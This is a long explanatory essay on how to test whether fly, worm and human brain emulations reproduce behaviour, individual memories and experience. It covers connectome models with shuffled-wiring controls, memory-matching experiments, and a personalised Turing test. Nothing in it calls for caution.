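Alexander Bates, a Harvard neurobiologist who studies fly brains, told The Verge that the later write-up still didn't explain the figure (*No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*). The figure is probably the 91 percent from Shiu and colleagues' tests of their brain model, which had no body. If so, it can't be a score for the walking, grooming and eating in the video.

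### What the video is evidence of

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people close to Eon. According to Mindplex, Kenneth Hayworth, who advises the company and runs the Brain Preservation Foundation, wrote that his most important advice had been not to declare a fly uploaded without very good evidence. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the system is not a full copy of a fly, and he prefers to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

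The main technical objection remains that a short script would make much the same video, and something close to this control already exists. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that NeuroMechFly's creators had published a video of their virtual fly doing a multi-step task without a connectome, and it looks remarkably like Eon's. The Carboncopies Foundation adds that a body with built-in stabilisers can turn a noisy or badly timed command into a tidy step. The virtual world also presents its challenges one at a time, so there is only one sensible thing to do at each moment and a viewer can't tell whether the brain model chose it.

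How much the video should change anyone's mind depends on the rival explanation. The model and a script attached to the same controllers would both produce the video almost every time, so the likelihood ratio between them is about 1. The video counts against the possibility that signals in the model never get from the sensory neurons to the right output cells. But Shiu and colleagues had already traced the sugar and grooming circuits in 2024, so a well-informed viewer learns little.

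A video that its makers chose is weaker still. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a poor controller produces a convincing clip in one run out of ten. If its makers film 20 runs and post the best, the chance that they have at least one convincing clip is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

A true emulation would almost certainly produce at least one successful run too, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.14. If the researchers had committed in advance to posting a single run and it succeeded, the ratio would be 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, assuming a true emulation succeeds 95 percent of the time and a false one 10 percent. There is no sign that Eon discarded failed runs, but its write-up doesn't say how many runs it did.

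### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a group at the University of Washington posted a deliberately absurd model. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Brunton, Abe and colleagues connected the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* to the simulated body of a fly. They modelled the worm's 302 neurons, setting the strength of each connection from its synapse count and its sign from the sending neuron's transmitter. They randomly wired the fly body's 148 sensors, which measure the position and movement of its legs and trunk, to the worm's 82 sensory neurons and never adjusted the links.

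Only the decoder learned. This separate artificial network read the worm's motor neurons and sent commands to the 42 actuators that move the fly's six legs. The researchers trained it with deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from a reward, and they rewarded it for matching the recorded leg movements of real flies. The fly then walked very realistically, with the right joint angles and coordination between the legs. Worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons in total.

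Brunton and colleagues conclude that a model can behave like an animal without resembling it biologically. They suggest that the worm's wiring contributed only activity rich enough for the decoder to use, and that a randomly connected network would have done as well. They didn't test this, and the reviewers asked why not in comments eLife published with the paper. One proposed replacing the worm's connectome with a shuffled version of it, a random network, or a simpler dynamical system.

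The reviewers also questioned whether the model is as meaningless as it looks. Walking is rhythmic, and worm circuits produce rhythms because worms undulate, so the decoder may have used a real worm rhythm to time a fly's steps. The same method might fail for a behaviour such as visual navigation. A third reviewer asked how Brunton and colleagues would have recognised a bad model that they hadn't built to be bad, such as one containing a fly brain with sensible sensory wiring.

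The missing control matters for explaining the sphinx, but much less for judging behaviour as evidence, because a system with no fly brain produced realistic fly walking whether the rhythm came from the worm or from the decoder's own feedback. The reviewer's last question is harder to dismiss, since the answer can't be inferred from the behaviour. Answering it would require changing the wiring and observing the effect.

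The sphinx also differs from the Eon fly in how its parts are joined. The Transmitter reported that Eon had used deep reinforcement learning to join its components, whereas Eon describes hand-set links and controllers that had learned to imitate flies. On Eon's account, the wiring contributes even less to the gait, because the controllers can walk without any brain.

OpenWorm is a long-running open project to simulate a whole worm. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues published BAAIWorm, a more complete loop of brain, body and environment, whose soft-bodied worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical as living worms do. *The embodied brain*, a review by Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026), lists BAAIWorm with two other worm models, one of how a rhythm drives crawling and one of how feedback shapes it. The worm work therefore mostly covers movement. Worms also mate, lay eggs and learn, but the review lists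 none of the three models for these behaviours.

The sphinx's rule for connection strengths comes from Zhao and colleagues' model. Much the same method can therefore help steer a worm in one program and make a fly walk in another, depending on what connects it to the body. The worm is still well suited to better tests, because it has few neurons, all of them named, and an experimenter can silence the same cell in the model and the animal.

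### Does the real wiring help?

The sphinx suggests that a good enough decoder can produce walking from almost any wiring. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the wiring still affects performance. Its controller, FlyGM, moves a virtual fly by passing signals along the connections of the FlyWire map. The researchers first trained FlyGM to copy an existing controller, then improved it with reinforcement learning. They trained networks with different wiring the same way and measured how far each strayed from the intended heading. The errors below are in degrees, so lower is better.

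| Network | Straight walk, 3 cm/s | Moderate turn | Sharpest turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring, with synapse counts and signs | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Fly wiring, all connections equal | 5.9 | 6.9 | 11.0 |
| Rewired, all connections equal | 7.8 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
| Random connections, all equal | 11.3 | 17.5 | 125.4 |
| Ordinary layered network | 7.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 |

The rewired network is the best control, because every neuron keeps its number of incoming and outgoing connections and only the partners change. Jin and colleagues emphasise the gap between 8.3 degrees for the fly network and 13.6 for the rewired one on the sharpest turn. But their fly network had synapse counts and signs, and the rewired one had neither. Without either, the fly network's figure is 11.0 degrees, which leaves about half the gap. They could have given the rewired network the original strengths, shuffled along with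 the connections, but they report no such test.

A further check weakens the claim a little more. FlyGM also learns a set of numbers for each neuron, which stand in for properties that the map doesn't record. Without these numbers, and with all connections made equal, the fly wiring had an error of 13.2 on the sharpest turn, almost the same as the rewired network's. It still did clearly better than the rewired network on the easier tasks. This is decent evidence that a fly's wiring is a good starting point for learning to walk.

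FlyGM's ability to walk well is very weak evidence that it works like a fly. A trained encoder compresses everything the body senses into one summary and sends it to every sensory neuron, so a smell neuron receives information about leg angles. A trained decoder then converts the network's output into 59 movement commands. FlyGM also treats glutamate as excitatory, although in flies it often inhibits. Since the network walks well with the signs of some connections reversed, it can't be relying on the fly's own computations everywhere.

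Comparisons with shuffled controls can also give different results depending on their details. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) describes a case where the outcome depended on how connections between the senses and the motor neurons were treated. It also cites Dhiman's work on a model of the fly's visual system, whose advantage over rewired versions largely disappeared when all the networks began training from a shared random starting point.

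Training can make networks with different wiring behave alike while leaving differences in their internal activity. Flies keep track of their heading with a ring of neurons that works like a compass. In a pilot for *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026), researchers trained networks with the real compass wiring and with shuffled versions. With 70 percent of the connections moved, the shuffled wiring held a heading over 40 time steps as well as the real wiring did. However, activity formed a ring in all four of the real networks that trained successfully and in none of the 12 shuffled ones. Testing only the heading would not have distinguished the real wiring from the heavily shuffled version.

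### When one number carries the result

One way to avoid a trained decoder is to leave the whole model untrained. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, did this with the female fly map that includes the nerve cord. They simulated it as a network of 172,433 integrate-and-fire neurons, kept the parameters from Shiu and colleagues' model, and put it in the NeuroMechFly body. The virtual fly searched nine walled arenas for 32 odour sources.

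The intact network reached 95 percent of the sources. Shuffling each neuron's partners, while keeping the number and signs of its connections, cut this to 18 percent. Every shuffled fly did worse than the worst intact one. When the researchers replayed a successful fly's leg commands from a slightly different starting direction, with the senses switched off, it reached only 2 percent, so the fly had been using sensory feedback. This is a far more careful test than Eon's video.

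Even so, the wiring contributed less than the scores suggest. Two hand-written rules link the brain to the world. One of them computes how the fly turns, roughly as

$$\text{turn} \propto V\,(c_{\text{left}} - c_{\text{right}})$$

where $c$ is the odour's strength on each side and $V$ is a single number that the program calculates from the output neurons of the mushroom body, the fly's odour-learning centre. Minnick and colleagues call this number the valence. If $V$ is positive the fly turns towards the odour, and if it is negative the fly turns away. The comparison between left and right, which is the part that finds the food, is in the rule.

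In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the model and tested it with and without the odour rule. With the rule, the rebuilt fly did somewhat worse than the original, reaching 22.8 of the 32 sources on average, but it still outperformed the shuffled network, which reached 6.2. Without the rule, the intact fly reached 1.9, no better than wandering at random. With $V$ fixed at 1 in every network, the intact wiring reached 23.5 sources, the shuffled wiring 22.9, and a network whose mushroom body no longer worked 24.8.

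The shuffled flies therefore failed because their $V$ was close to zero, and any source of a large enough positive number would have worked. The wiring does produce that number, which is a real finding, but it isn't a navigation circuit. Minnick and colleagues had already found the same effect in one arena, and they say it doesn't show that the connectome computes the turn. Their network also gives nearly the same mushroom-body output for any odour unless they weaken one class of synapse, so $V$ indicates that an odour is present more than it evaluates the odour.

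### Designing a test that fakes fail

Anyone making claims about an emulation should say where each part of the model came from before it is tested. The table lists these sources for the five fly-bodied models, along with what happened when someone changed the wiring.

| Model | Brain wiring | Link between brain and body | Result with other wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eon Systems | Female fly, brain only | Hand-picked neurons, controllers that learned to imitate flies | None reported |
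| *The digital sphinx* | Worm | Random sensory links, trained decoder | Not run |
| Jin and colleagues | Female fly, brain only | Trained encoder and decoder | Larger heading errors |
| Minnick and colleagues | Female fly, brain and nerve cord | Hand-written rules | Far fewer sources found, until someone fixes $V$ |
| Muñoz Arias | One female and one male, brain and nerve cord | Fixed map from motor neurons to joints, with engineered controllers for walking and flight | Leg reflex weaker in most tests |

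The tester should then swap the brain model and keep everything else the same. Useful replacements include a random signal, a short script, another species' connectome and several kinds of shuffled connectome, from gentle shuffles to severe ones. Muñoz Arias tested whether sugar on the fly's mouthparts would still drive the proboscis motor neuron after shuffling. Exchanging targets freely across the nervous system eliminated the response, and shuffling each neuron's synapse counts among its outputs almost eliminated it. The response survived exchanges between neurons of the same type.

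If a behaviour stays the same when neurons of one type swap connections with each other, as in that last result, it depends on the wiring between types, which is broadly similar from fly to fly. Reproducing that behaviour is therefore evidence that an emulation captures a typical fly reasonably well, but hardly any evidence that it captures a particular one.

One shuffled network isn't enough, because shuffled networks vary. If the real wiring were no different from the shuffled kind, it would still score highest or lowest in a group containing $n$ shuffled networks with probability

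$$\frac{2}{n+1}$$

With five shuffled networks, the number Muñoz Arias used at each level, this happens one time in three. Reducing the chance to 5 percent takes 39 shuffled networks.

The next test is how the emulation behaves in new situations. Eon's fly encountered dust and sugar one after the other. A tester could present both at once, mix something bitter into the sugar or put a wall in the way, after filming living flies in the same situations for comparison. A script can handle any of these situations if its author anticipated it, so the tester should keep the choice secret, as with perturbations.

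Perturbation tests work for behaviour too, and they are harder to fake. Minnick and colleagues turned off their steering rules and stimulated single types of descending neuron. Stimulating DNa01 on the left and on the right turned the virtual fly in opposite directions, as it should. But two other tests showed mismatches that a good score for finding food would not have revealed. Stimulating DNa02 on both sides made the model speed up, whereas it slows a living fly. Stimulating DNp09 made the model slow down and turn, whereas living flies usually walk forward and sometimes freeze.

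Testing by removal needs its own control, since any large lesion may harm a model. When Minnick and colleagues removed the mushroom body, the fly reached none of the three sources in one arena. When they removed the same number of neurons at random, it reached 2.55 on average. The loss was therefore specific to the mushroom body, though in this model removing it mainly means losing $V$.

An emulation can pass a learning test without having learned. Minnick and colleagues let a simulated reward-and-punishment signal weaken certain synapses in the mushroom body while the fly smelled an odour. All 20 flies reached the source before training, and none did afterwards. But the same signal without any odour produced nearly the same result, because about two thirds of the cells that encode odours were active all the time. The flies had not learned anything about the smell, though without this control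 they would have appeared to. After the researchers turned down one class of synapse that kept those cells active, only flies that received the signal and the odour together avoided the source.

Internal states are a good test of current models because the models mostly lack them. Hungry and well-fed flies respond differently to the same drop of sugar. A tester can film both groups, then ask the modeller to reproduce both patterns from one model by changing only its hunger. Eon's fly has no hunger to change, so it would respond alike in both conditions. A modeller could add a "hungry" setting that turns up feeding, so the test is more demanding if the same setting must also predict other effects of hunger the modeller hasn't seen, such as changes in how far the fly walks.

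### What behaviour does show

For all these problems, behaviour is a good way to find out that a model is wrong. Suppose that 99.9 percent of true fly emulations could stand up and that 90 percent of fakes could too. Passing the test gives a likelihood ratio of 0.999/0.90, or 1.11, which is almost worthless. The ratio for failing is

$$\frac{1 - 0.999}{1 - 0.90} = 0.01$$

so a failure cuts the odds that the emulation is real by a factor of 100. A test that is far too easy to prove anything can still rule a model out. The tester does have to allow for off days. Living flies often ignore food, so a model that ignores it once hasn't failed.

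Neither connectome in Muñoz Arias's study could keep the body standing when its motor neurons moved the legs directly. The body sagged to the same height as a limp one, and the six legs never coordinated into a walk. Some abilities came from the wiring, including a reflex that stiffens a leg when something pushes it. An engineered walking controller could have hidden the failure completely. The study used one for its walking experiments, but labelled it as engineered.

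Failures can also point to what is missing. In Minnick and colleagues' model, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump could not drive the jump muscle's motor neuron. The map leaves out the gap junctions that living flies have there, and adding an electrical connection by hand made the link work. Muñoz Arias found that sugar on the feet never triggered proboscis extension in a model, though it does in real flies. The route from the feet takes three or four steps instead of two, and its excitation is at least 20 times weaker, so a model that sets connection strength directly from synapse counts can't carry the signal.

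Behaviour also reveals faults that appear only when the parts run together. Flies sense rotation with halteres, small club-shaped organs behind the wings. Muñoz Arias simulated them and, testing this part of the model alone, found that their signals drove the steering muscles in the right direction to oppose a roll of the body. In free flight, the model failed to correct disturbances, and the simulated fly tipped past 45 degrees within about a quarter of a second. The fault may lie outside the nervous system, because the virtual body's spin died away about four times faster than a real fly's.

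## Checking whether an individual's memories and traits survived

Nearly every hungry fly extends its proboscis towards sugar. A model that does the same may be a good model of flies, but this behaviour is hardly evidence that it preserved the one female whose brain FlyWire mapped. Anyone who claims to have uploaded her has to show that the model shares a trait that set her apart from other flies, such as a habit or something she had learned. For animals at level 5, individual emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom say it should be possible to recognise the particular animal.

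### A model that learns is still a typical fly

Minnick and colleagues' virtual fly learned to avoid an odour. Asis (2026), in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, tested this kind of learning in more depth. In the mushroom body, each odour activates a small set of neurons called Kenyon cells. If punishment arrives at the same time, dopamine weakens the synapses from those cells to the output neurons that would make the fly approach. Asis applied this rule to 18,674 connections in the FlyWire model. The model has no pain sensors, so Asis simulated punishment by making 12 dopamine neurons fire.

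After 30 pairings, the approach neurons' response to the punished odour fell from 11.3 to 0.3 spikes per second, while responses to two other odours changed little. The model then learned a second odour and kept 88 percent of the effect of the first. Asis had to adjust the network by hand to get these results, for example by multiplying one set of connections by eight so that each odour activated enough Kenyon cells.

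None of this learning came from the scanned fly. She was seven days old when she died and may well have learned something about smells, but nobody recorded what, so nobody can check whether the model has it. Asis ran each test five times on the same simulated brain, changing only the random noise, so the runs can't show how one fly differs from another.

*When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) describes a mushroom-body model that learns 60 odours in sequence, some good and some bad. Ignoring which Kenyon cell was which within a subtype made no clear difference in 97 percent of the parameter settings. The pattern of connections between whole subtypes and the output neurons did affect learning, but flies probably share most of that pattern. A model can therefore learn well without containing anything specific to one fly.

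The trace of a memory may also be faint. In Asis's results, the connections that could change were on average only 1.5 percent weaker after training and a pause, yet the model kept nearly all of its learned response. If a living fly stores a memory by weakening synapses without removing them, a model that infers connection strength from synapse counts won't contain that memory.

### Where the brain keeps long-term memories

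An upload can keep a memory only if the scan captures whatever holds it. Ongoing electrical activity can't be what holds long-term memories, because they survive when it stops. In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, surgeons cool the patient until the brain's electrical activity stops. According to *Structural brain preservation*, this has no major effect on long-term memory or personality. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* describes worms that still showed a learned behaviour after researchers froze and revived them. One of the paper's authors ran that experiment, and nobody has independently replicated it.

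So some lasting structure must hold these memories, but researchers disagree about which. The usual answer is the pattern and strength of synapses. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) lists other candidates, including chemical changes inside cells, ion channels that make a neuron easier or harder to excite, the insulation around axons, and the mesh of molecules between cells. Several of these may work together or back one another up.

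The best evidence that particular cells take part in a memory comes from experiments on engrams, the physical traces of memories. In 2012, researchers tagged neurons in the mouse hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories, and later made the animal recall a specific memory by switching those neurons on with light. Others have since erased memories and created false ones. A 2016 review described "a clear consensus" that the engram lies in specific groups of synapses. But switching a cell on shows only that it takes part in a memory, not whether the memory is stored in its synapses or inside the cell.

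A 2025 electron microscopy study in *Science* complicates the synaptic account (abstract reproduced in Carboncopies, 2025). It reconstructed mouse hippocampal tissue after learning. Neurons that had been active during the learning showed no strong preference for connecting with each other, contrary to the slogan "cells that fire together wire together." They had formed more contact points that each served several partners, whether or not those partners had been active. Some individual synapses had also grown stronger, and the cells' contacts with astrocytes had changed. A list of which neurons connect to which would miss part of this, although a scan that measured the size of every synapse might catch more.

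Other findings suggest that neurons may store some information inside the cell. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues note that dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit, disappear from hippocampal neurons in the cold and return in the same places on warming, so something other than the spine may record its location. In 2014, Johansson and colleagues trained single neurons in the cerebellum to pause their firing after a set interval, and argued that the neuron itself stores the interval. If many memories are stored inside neurons, an emulation that copied the wiring perfectly but used generic cells would lose them.

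### What neuroscientists think

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024 to find out whether the consensus existed. Of these, 33 had published on engrams and related topics, and 279 had contributed to a computational neuroscience conference.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Could someone in principle read a specific, non-trivial memory from a static snapshot of a whole brain, including its molecules? | 45.6% agreed, 32.1% disagreed |
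| Do long-term memories consist mainly of changes in connections and synaptic strengths, and not of molecular details? | 70.5% agreed |
| How likely is it that an ideally preserved brain keeps enough information to decode at least some long-term memories? | Median 41% |
| How likely is it that an emulation could reproduce the animal's memories, using its brain structure and recordings from others of its species? | Median 40% |
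| How likely is the same if researchers had also recorded from that animal while it was alive? | Median 62% |

Decoding one memory takes far less information than reproducing all of them, yet the median answers for the two are almost the same. Perhaps many respondents think that the brain's structure holds either nearly everything or nearly nothing. The answers about decoding fit this explanation, because they cluster around 10 percent and 75 percent, with few near the median.

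The rise from 40 to 62 percent supports recording from an animal before scanning it. A majority also thought that reading out a memory would require measuring at least some individual molecules. This is consistent with the 70.5 percent who favoured synapses, since molecules help to set a synapse's strength, but it suggests that most of them would think a wiring diagram alone insufficient.

These are opinions from the 7 to 12 percent of each group who replied. The engram researchers' median estimate for decoding was 30 percent, against 50 percent for the others, but with so few experts the difference could be chance. Two of the survey's three authors also have ties to groups with an interest in the subject. Kendziorra works for a foundation that promotes preserving people after death, and Zeleznikow-Johnston is a contact for a group that offers a prize for decoding memories. Still, such wide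 disagreement among the respondents is good evidence that nobody can treat a complete connectome as proof of preserved memories.

### Reading a memory from a scan

If a scientist could tell from a scanned brain what the animal had learned, that would show directly that the scan contains a memory. Aspirational Neuroscience, a community run by Kenneth Hayworth, offers $100,000 to the first group that can do this for a "non-trivial" memory using only a static map of synapses, according to Preserving Hope's *The Brain Preservation Foundation*. Nobody appears to have won by early December 2026. Society for Neuroscience's *Satellite Events* lists the group's meeting planned for 16 November, with a panel on recent progress and an award ceremony for relevant experiments, but mentions no winner of the prize. The group's awards can go to research on typical animals, and the 2025 nominees included the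 fly model by Shiu and colleagues, according to University of Puerto Rico's *Institute Research Recognized at Society for Neuroscience 2025*.

What counts as a non-trivial memory is still under discussion. Middlebrooks (2025), in *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections?*, introduces a panel of five experts who met to discuss it. In the recording, Brain Inspired's *BI 227 Decoding Memories* (2025), all five guessed that someone would decode such a memory from a synaptic map within about five years, while Middlebrooks, who chaired the panel, guessed 30 years or more.

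Several panellists wanted to measure a memory in bits. Whether a mouse learned to turn left or right in a maze is one bit, so a guess would be right half the time. Helene Schmidt, who maps the hippocampus, proposed teaching 10 or 20 mice to cross the same obstacles, each in a different order, and then predicting each mouse's order from its wiring. Five obstacles allow 120 orders, or about seven bits, so a guess would be right less than one percent of the time. Her test also requires researchers to work out what each mouse learned, not only that it learned something.

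The panel's favourite candidate was the zebra finch, which learns one song by copying an adult. One theory is that neurons in a region called HVC time the song by firing one after another in a long chain. If so, researchers should be able to read the lengths of the song's parts from the chain. Earlier microscopy found connections consistent with such chains, but one panellist who liked the experiment guessed that the chain wouldn't be there.

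Efforts to link an individual bird's song to its connectome are still at an early stage. The Max Planck Institute for Biological Intelligence's *Research Group Circuits of Birdsong* lists this as a long-term goal. *Connectome analysis methods for a neural circuit central to imitation learning* only describes plans to map another song-related region at two stages of learning.

Failing to decode a memory wouldn't prove that the scan had lost it, because researchers may not know how the brain encodes it. An emulation avoids this problem because its builders don't have to understand the encoding if the animal's learned behaviour reappears when they run the model.

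### Matching emulations to their originals

The decisive experiment in a small animal would test emulations of several individuals at once. With 20 flies, for example, one team would train some to avoid an odour, leave the rest untrained, and record each fly's behaviour and the activity in part of its brain as it meets various odours. A second team would scan the flies and build 20 emulations without knowing which flies were trained. A third team would receive the emulations under code numbers, test them with the same odours, and match each one to the fly whose records it most resembles.

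If the emulations contained nothing specific to their originals, each would have a 1 in 20 chance of landing on the right fly. With 20 emulations, that gives one correct pair on average. The probability of exactly $k$ correct pairs is very nearly

$$P(k) \approx \frac{e^{-1}}{k!}$$

so the probability of five or more is

$$1 - e^{-1}\left(1 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{1}{24}\right) \approx 0.004$$

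Five or more correct pairs out of 20 would happen by luck only about 0.4 percent of the time. If real emulations let the third team identify the right fly 30 percent of the time, the team would get five or more pairs right in roughly three experiments out of four. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 200 over emulations with no individual information.

That calculation is too generous to the plain version of the experiment, in which ten flies are trained and ten are not. An emulation might preserve nothing about its fly except whether it was trained. The third team could then sort the emulations into the correct two groups and guess within each, which would produce one correct pair per group on average, or two in total. The same thing happens if the scans reveal a fly's sex, age or hatching date.

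| What the emulations reveal | Correct pairs expected by luck | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the individual | 1 | 0.4% |
| Which of two equal groups the fly belongs to | 2 | 5% |
| Which of four equal groups the fly belongs to | 4 | 37% |

One remedy is to require more correct pairs. With two groups, the tester needs seven to bring the chance of passing by luck down to about 0.5 percent. It is better to use flies of the same sex and age and teach each one a different lesson. Five odours, each either punished or not, allow 32 lessons, enough for all 20 flies. If flies can't remember that much, some will have to share a lesson, and the tester should account for this when calculating the odds.

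The teams also need to control which recordings the builders receive. Builders will probably want recordings of each living fly to set the model's parameters. If those include the fly's responses to the punished odour, fitting the model to them could put the memory into the model even if the scan had missed it. The first team should therefore hand over recordings made during unrelated activity, such as watching moving stripes, and withhold any that involve the trained odours.

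A further control is to rebuild each emulation using the average synaptic strength for each pair of cell types in place of the fly's own. If the third team still matches just as many emulations, the information came from something other than the fly's synaptic strengths, perhaps the recordings or an anatomical difference unrelated to the training.

To estimate how good the matching can be, the first team can test every living fly twice, and the third team can try to pair the two sets of records. If the flies behave so erratically that the team can pair only eight of the 20 correctly, then perfect emulations should produce no more than about eight correct matches.

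A correct match is not enough for level 5, which requires an emulation to be closer to its original than any other brain is, so the tester should also rank the emulation against the other 19 living flies by how closely each resembles the original. A crude model with one recognisable quirk could be matched correctly and still rank last. Individual flies also have lasting habits, such as turning left more often than right. A match based on these habits would show that some of the individual's traits survived, and the tester should score these habits separately from the trained lessons.

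Running this experiment on 20 whole flies would take about 770 person-years of proofreading at the rate for the first complete female brain and nerve cord. Worms would be an easier start because they have so few neurons and can learn, but their wiring varies so little from worm to worm that a memory may lie mostly in chemistry that a scan misses.

A team could also rehearse the procedure in software, much as the Brain Emulation Challenge plans to do for scanning. Asis's code for training the brain model is public, so the team could train 20 copies on different odours, pass them through a simulated scan that blurs the synaptic strengths, and count how many the matchers can still pair. This would show how precisely a real scan must measure synapses to preserve that kind of memory.

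### The personalised Turing test

The obvious way to test an emulation of a person is to talk to it. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges written messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a personalised version, in which judges who know the person well try to tell whether the answers come from that person or from the emulation.

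The best argument against having friends judge an emulation is the diary-trained language model that Zanichelli and colleagues use to explain simulation. Friends can check only what they know about the person, which is mostly what the person said, wrote or did in front of them. Much of that may also be in the person's diary, emails and messages. A model trained on these could answer the friends' questions in the right tone without containing anything from the person's brain. If an emulation and a language model would both convince the friends, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so convincing them is little evidence that the person's memories and traits survived.

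By a rough calculation, the model needs only a small fraction of what a person remembers. Someone who writes 2,000 characters a day in a diary for 50 years produces 36.5 million characters. English text carries about one bit of information per character, so the diary holds roughly 40 million bits. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 1986 estimate by Landauer, based on memory experiments, that a person retains about a billion bits. On that estimate the diary covers at most 4 percent of what the writer remembers, and other estimates of the brain's capacity are thousands of times higher. The language model fills in the rest from other people's writing, and friends will rarely ask about something it can't guess.

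The test is still worth running because a bad failure would be evidence against the emulation, just as an emulated fly's inability to stand would be. But passing it is little evidence that memories survived unless the questions cover things that no diary contains.

### Memories that were never written down

A useful test question has an answer that the person knows and that no outsider could find or guess. Before the scan, the person could spend some weeks with an interviewer listing small, private memories, such as what was on the windowsill of a childhood bedroom. The answers have to be recorded, because nobody can ask the original after a destructive scan. A custodian with no role in building the emulation should keep them on paper or on a computer with no network connection.

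The custodian can also prove later that nobody changed the answers, by publishing a cryptographic hash of each one before the scan. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and changing even one letter of the document gives a completely different code. The published hash doesn't reveal the answer, because the custodian adds a long random number to the answer before hashing it. Without that number, someone could work out a short answer by hashing every likely guess. When the custodian opens the file, anyone can recalculate the hashes and check that they match the published ones.

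Some private memories are easy to guess, such as a plant on a childhood windowsill. The testers should therefore build the best imitation of the person they can while the person is alive, by training a language model on everything the person has written and letting friends and siblings contribute. They should then give the model the test questions and discard any it answers correctly.

Testers can avoid guessable answers by teaching the person something new. Suppose a computer picks 100 pairs of unrelated words at random, and the person learns them some weeks before the scan. The emulation then sees the first word of each pair and chooses its partner from ten options. A model without the person's memories would get about 10 right, give or take 3. A score of 30 would be almost impossible by luck.

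A score of 30 doesn't mean that 30 memories survived, because some correct answers are guesses. If $s$ is the share of correct answers, the share actually remembered is about

$$r = \frac{s - 0.1}{0.9}$$

which gives 22 percent for a score of 30. If the living person scored 60 just before the scan, they remembered about 56 percent. The emulation would then have kept roughly 40 percent of the person's memories of these pairs, not the half that the raw scores suggest.

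Recent memories may not be typical of older ones. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues cite experiments in which blocking protein production disrupted a memory if it was done during or shortly after training, but not six or more days later, so the brain seems to treat new memories differently at first. The person should learn some word pairs a year before the scan, some a month before and some in the last few days. If the emulation recalls only the oldest set, the scan or the model probably misses something that recent memories depend on. Recalling word pairs also wouldn't show that skills or memories of events survived, and the survey didn't ask about these separately. An emulation with a body could be tested on a piece of music or a sequence of finger movements the person had learned.

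Tests of traits need the same care. A language model trained on someone's diary could probably fill in a personality questionnaire as that person would. It would have more trouble predicting which picture the person prefers in each of several hundred pairs of unfamiliar abstract pictures. The person should make these choices twice before the scan, to show how consistent they are, and a sibling should make them too. The emulation's choices would have to match the person's more often than the sibling's do.

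### Lost memories and invented ones

An emulation that can't recall something may say that it doesn't remember, or it may tell a convincing story about something that never happened. One would expect the diary-trained model to invent such a story. But people with some kinds of brain damage also invent memories and sincerely believe them, and a flawed emulation might do the same. An invented memory is therefore evidence that the emulation's memory is faulty, but it doesn't prove that the emulation is only a simulation.

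Testers can measure both kinds of failure by mixing real events with invented ones. For example, the person might supply 40 real events that nobody had written down before, and the testers might make up 40 similar ones. The testers then ask the emulation whether each event happened.

| | "Yes" to real events | "Yes" to invented events |
|---|---|---|
| The living person, before the scan | 36 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
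| An emulation that has lost memories | 20 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| A model that invents memories | 36 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

A model that invents memories can't tell a real event from a made-up one, but a tester who asked only about real events would conclude that it remembers as well as the person did. An emulation with gaps in its memory gives fewer correct answers about real events, but it can still tell them from made-up ones, so it has kept part of the person's memory.

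A memory that the emulation fails to recall may still be present but hard to reach. People often relearn forgotten material faster than new material. If the emulation can learn, the testers can teach it the word pairs it failed to recall, mixed with new pairs of equal difficulty. If it learned the old pairs faster, that would mean some trace of them remains.

The memory may also be in the scan but missing from the model, for example if the images show the size of every synapse but the builders used only the number of synapses. A team could then recover the memory years later by building a better model from the same images. The custodian should therefore open only some of the sealed answers for each test and save the rest for later models, because answers cannot be reused once they are public.

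## Whether matching function is enough for experience

An emulation could pass every check so far and still feel nothing. Its neurons could respond to stimulation as the living ones did, and it could recall word pairs the person learned a month before the scan. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache hurts, "qualia." Researchers who agree on every measurement can still disagree about whether the emulation has qualia, because they disagree about what qualia depend on.

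### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Functionalism is the view that mental states depend on how a system's parts interact, not on what they are made of. A functionalist would expect the emulation to have the original's experiences if it reproduces the interactions that matter. In the best-known defence of this conclusion, *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) argued that any system with the same fine-grained functional organization as a conscious one has exactly the same kind of experiences. A functional organization is a list of components, the states each one can be in, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the others and on outside inputs. The description has to be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. For a brain, he thought the level of neurons would probably suffice.

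His first argument, called fading qualia, starts by assuming that he is wrong:

1. Suppose that Robot, a silicon copy of someone's brain, has the same functional organization as that person but no experience.
2. Then there is a series of systems between the person and Robot. In each one, a chip has taken over the job of one more neuron. They all have the same organization, so they all behave alike.
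3. Somewhere along the series experience disappears, either suddenly or gradually.
4. If it disappears suddenly, swapping a single neuron wipes out a whole field of experience. Chalmers finds this very implausible, because no known fundamental law contains a jump of that kind.
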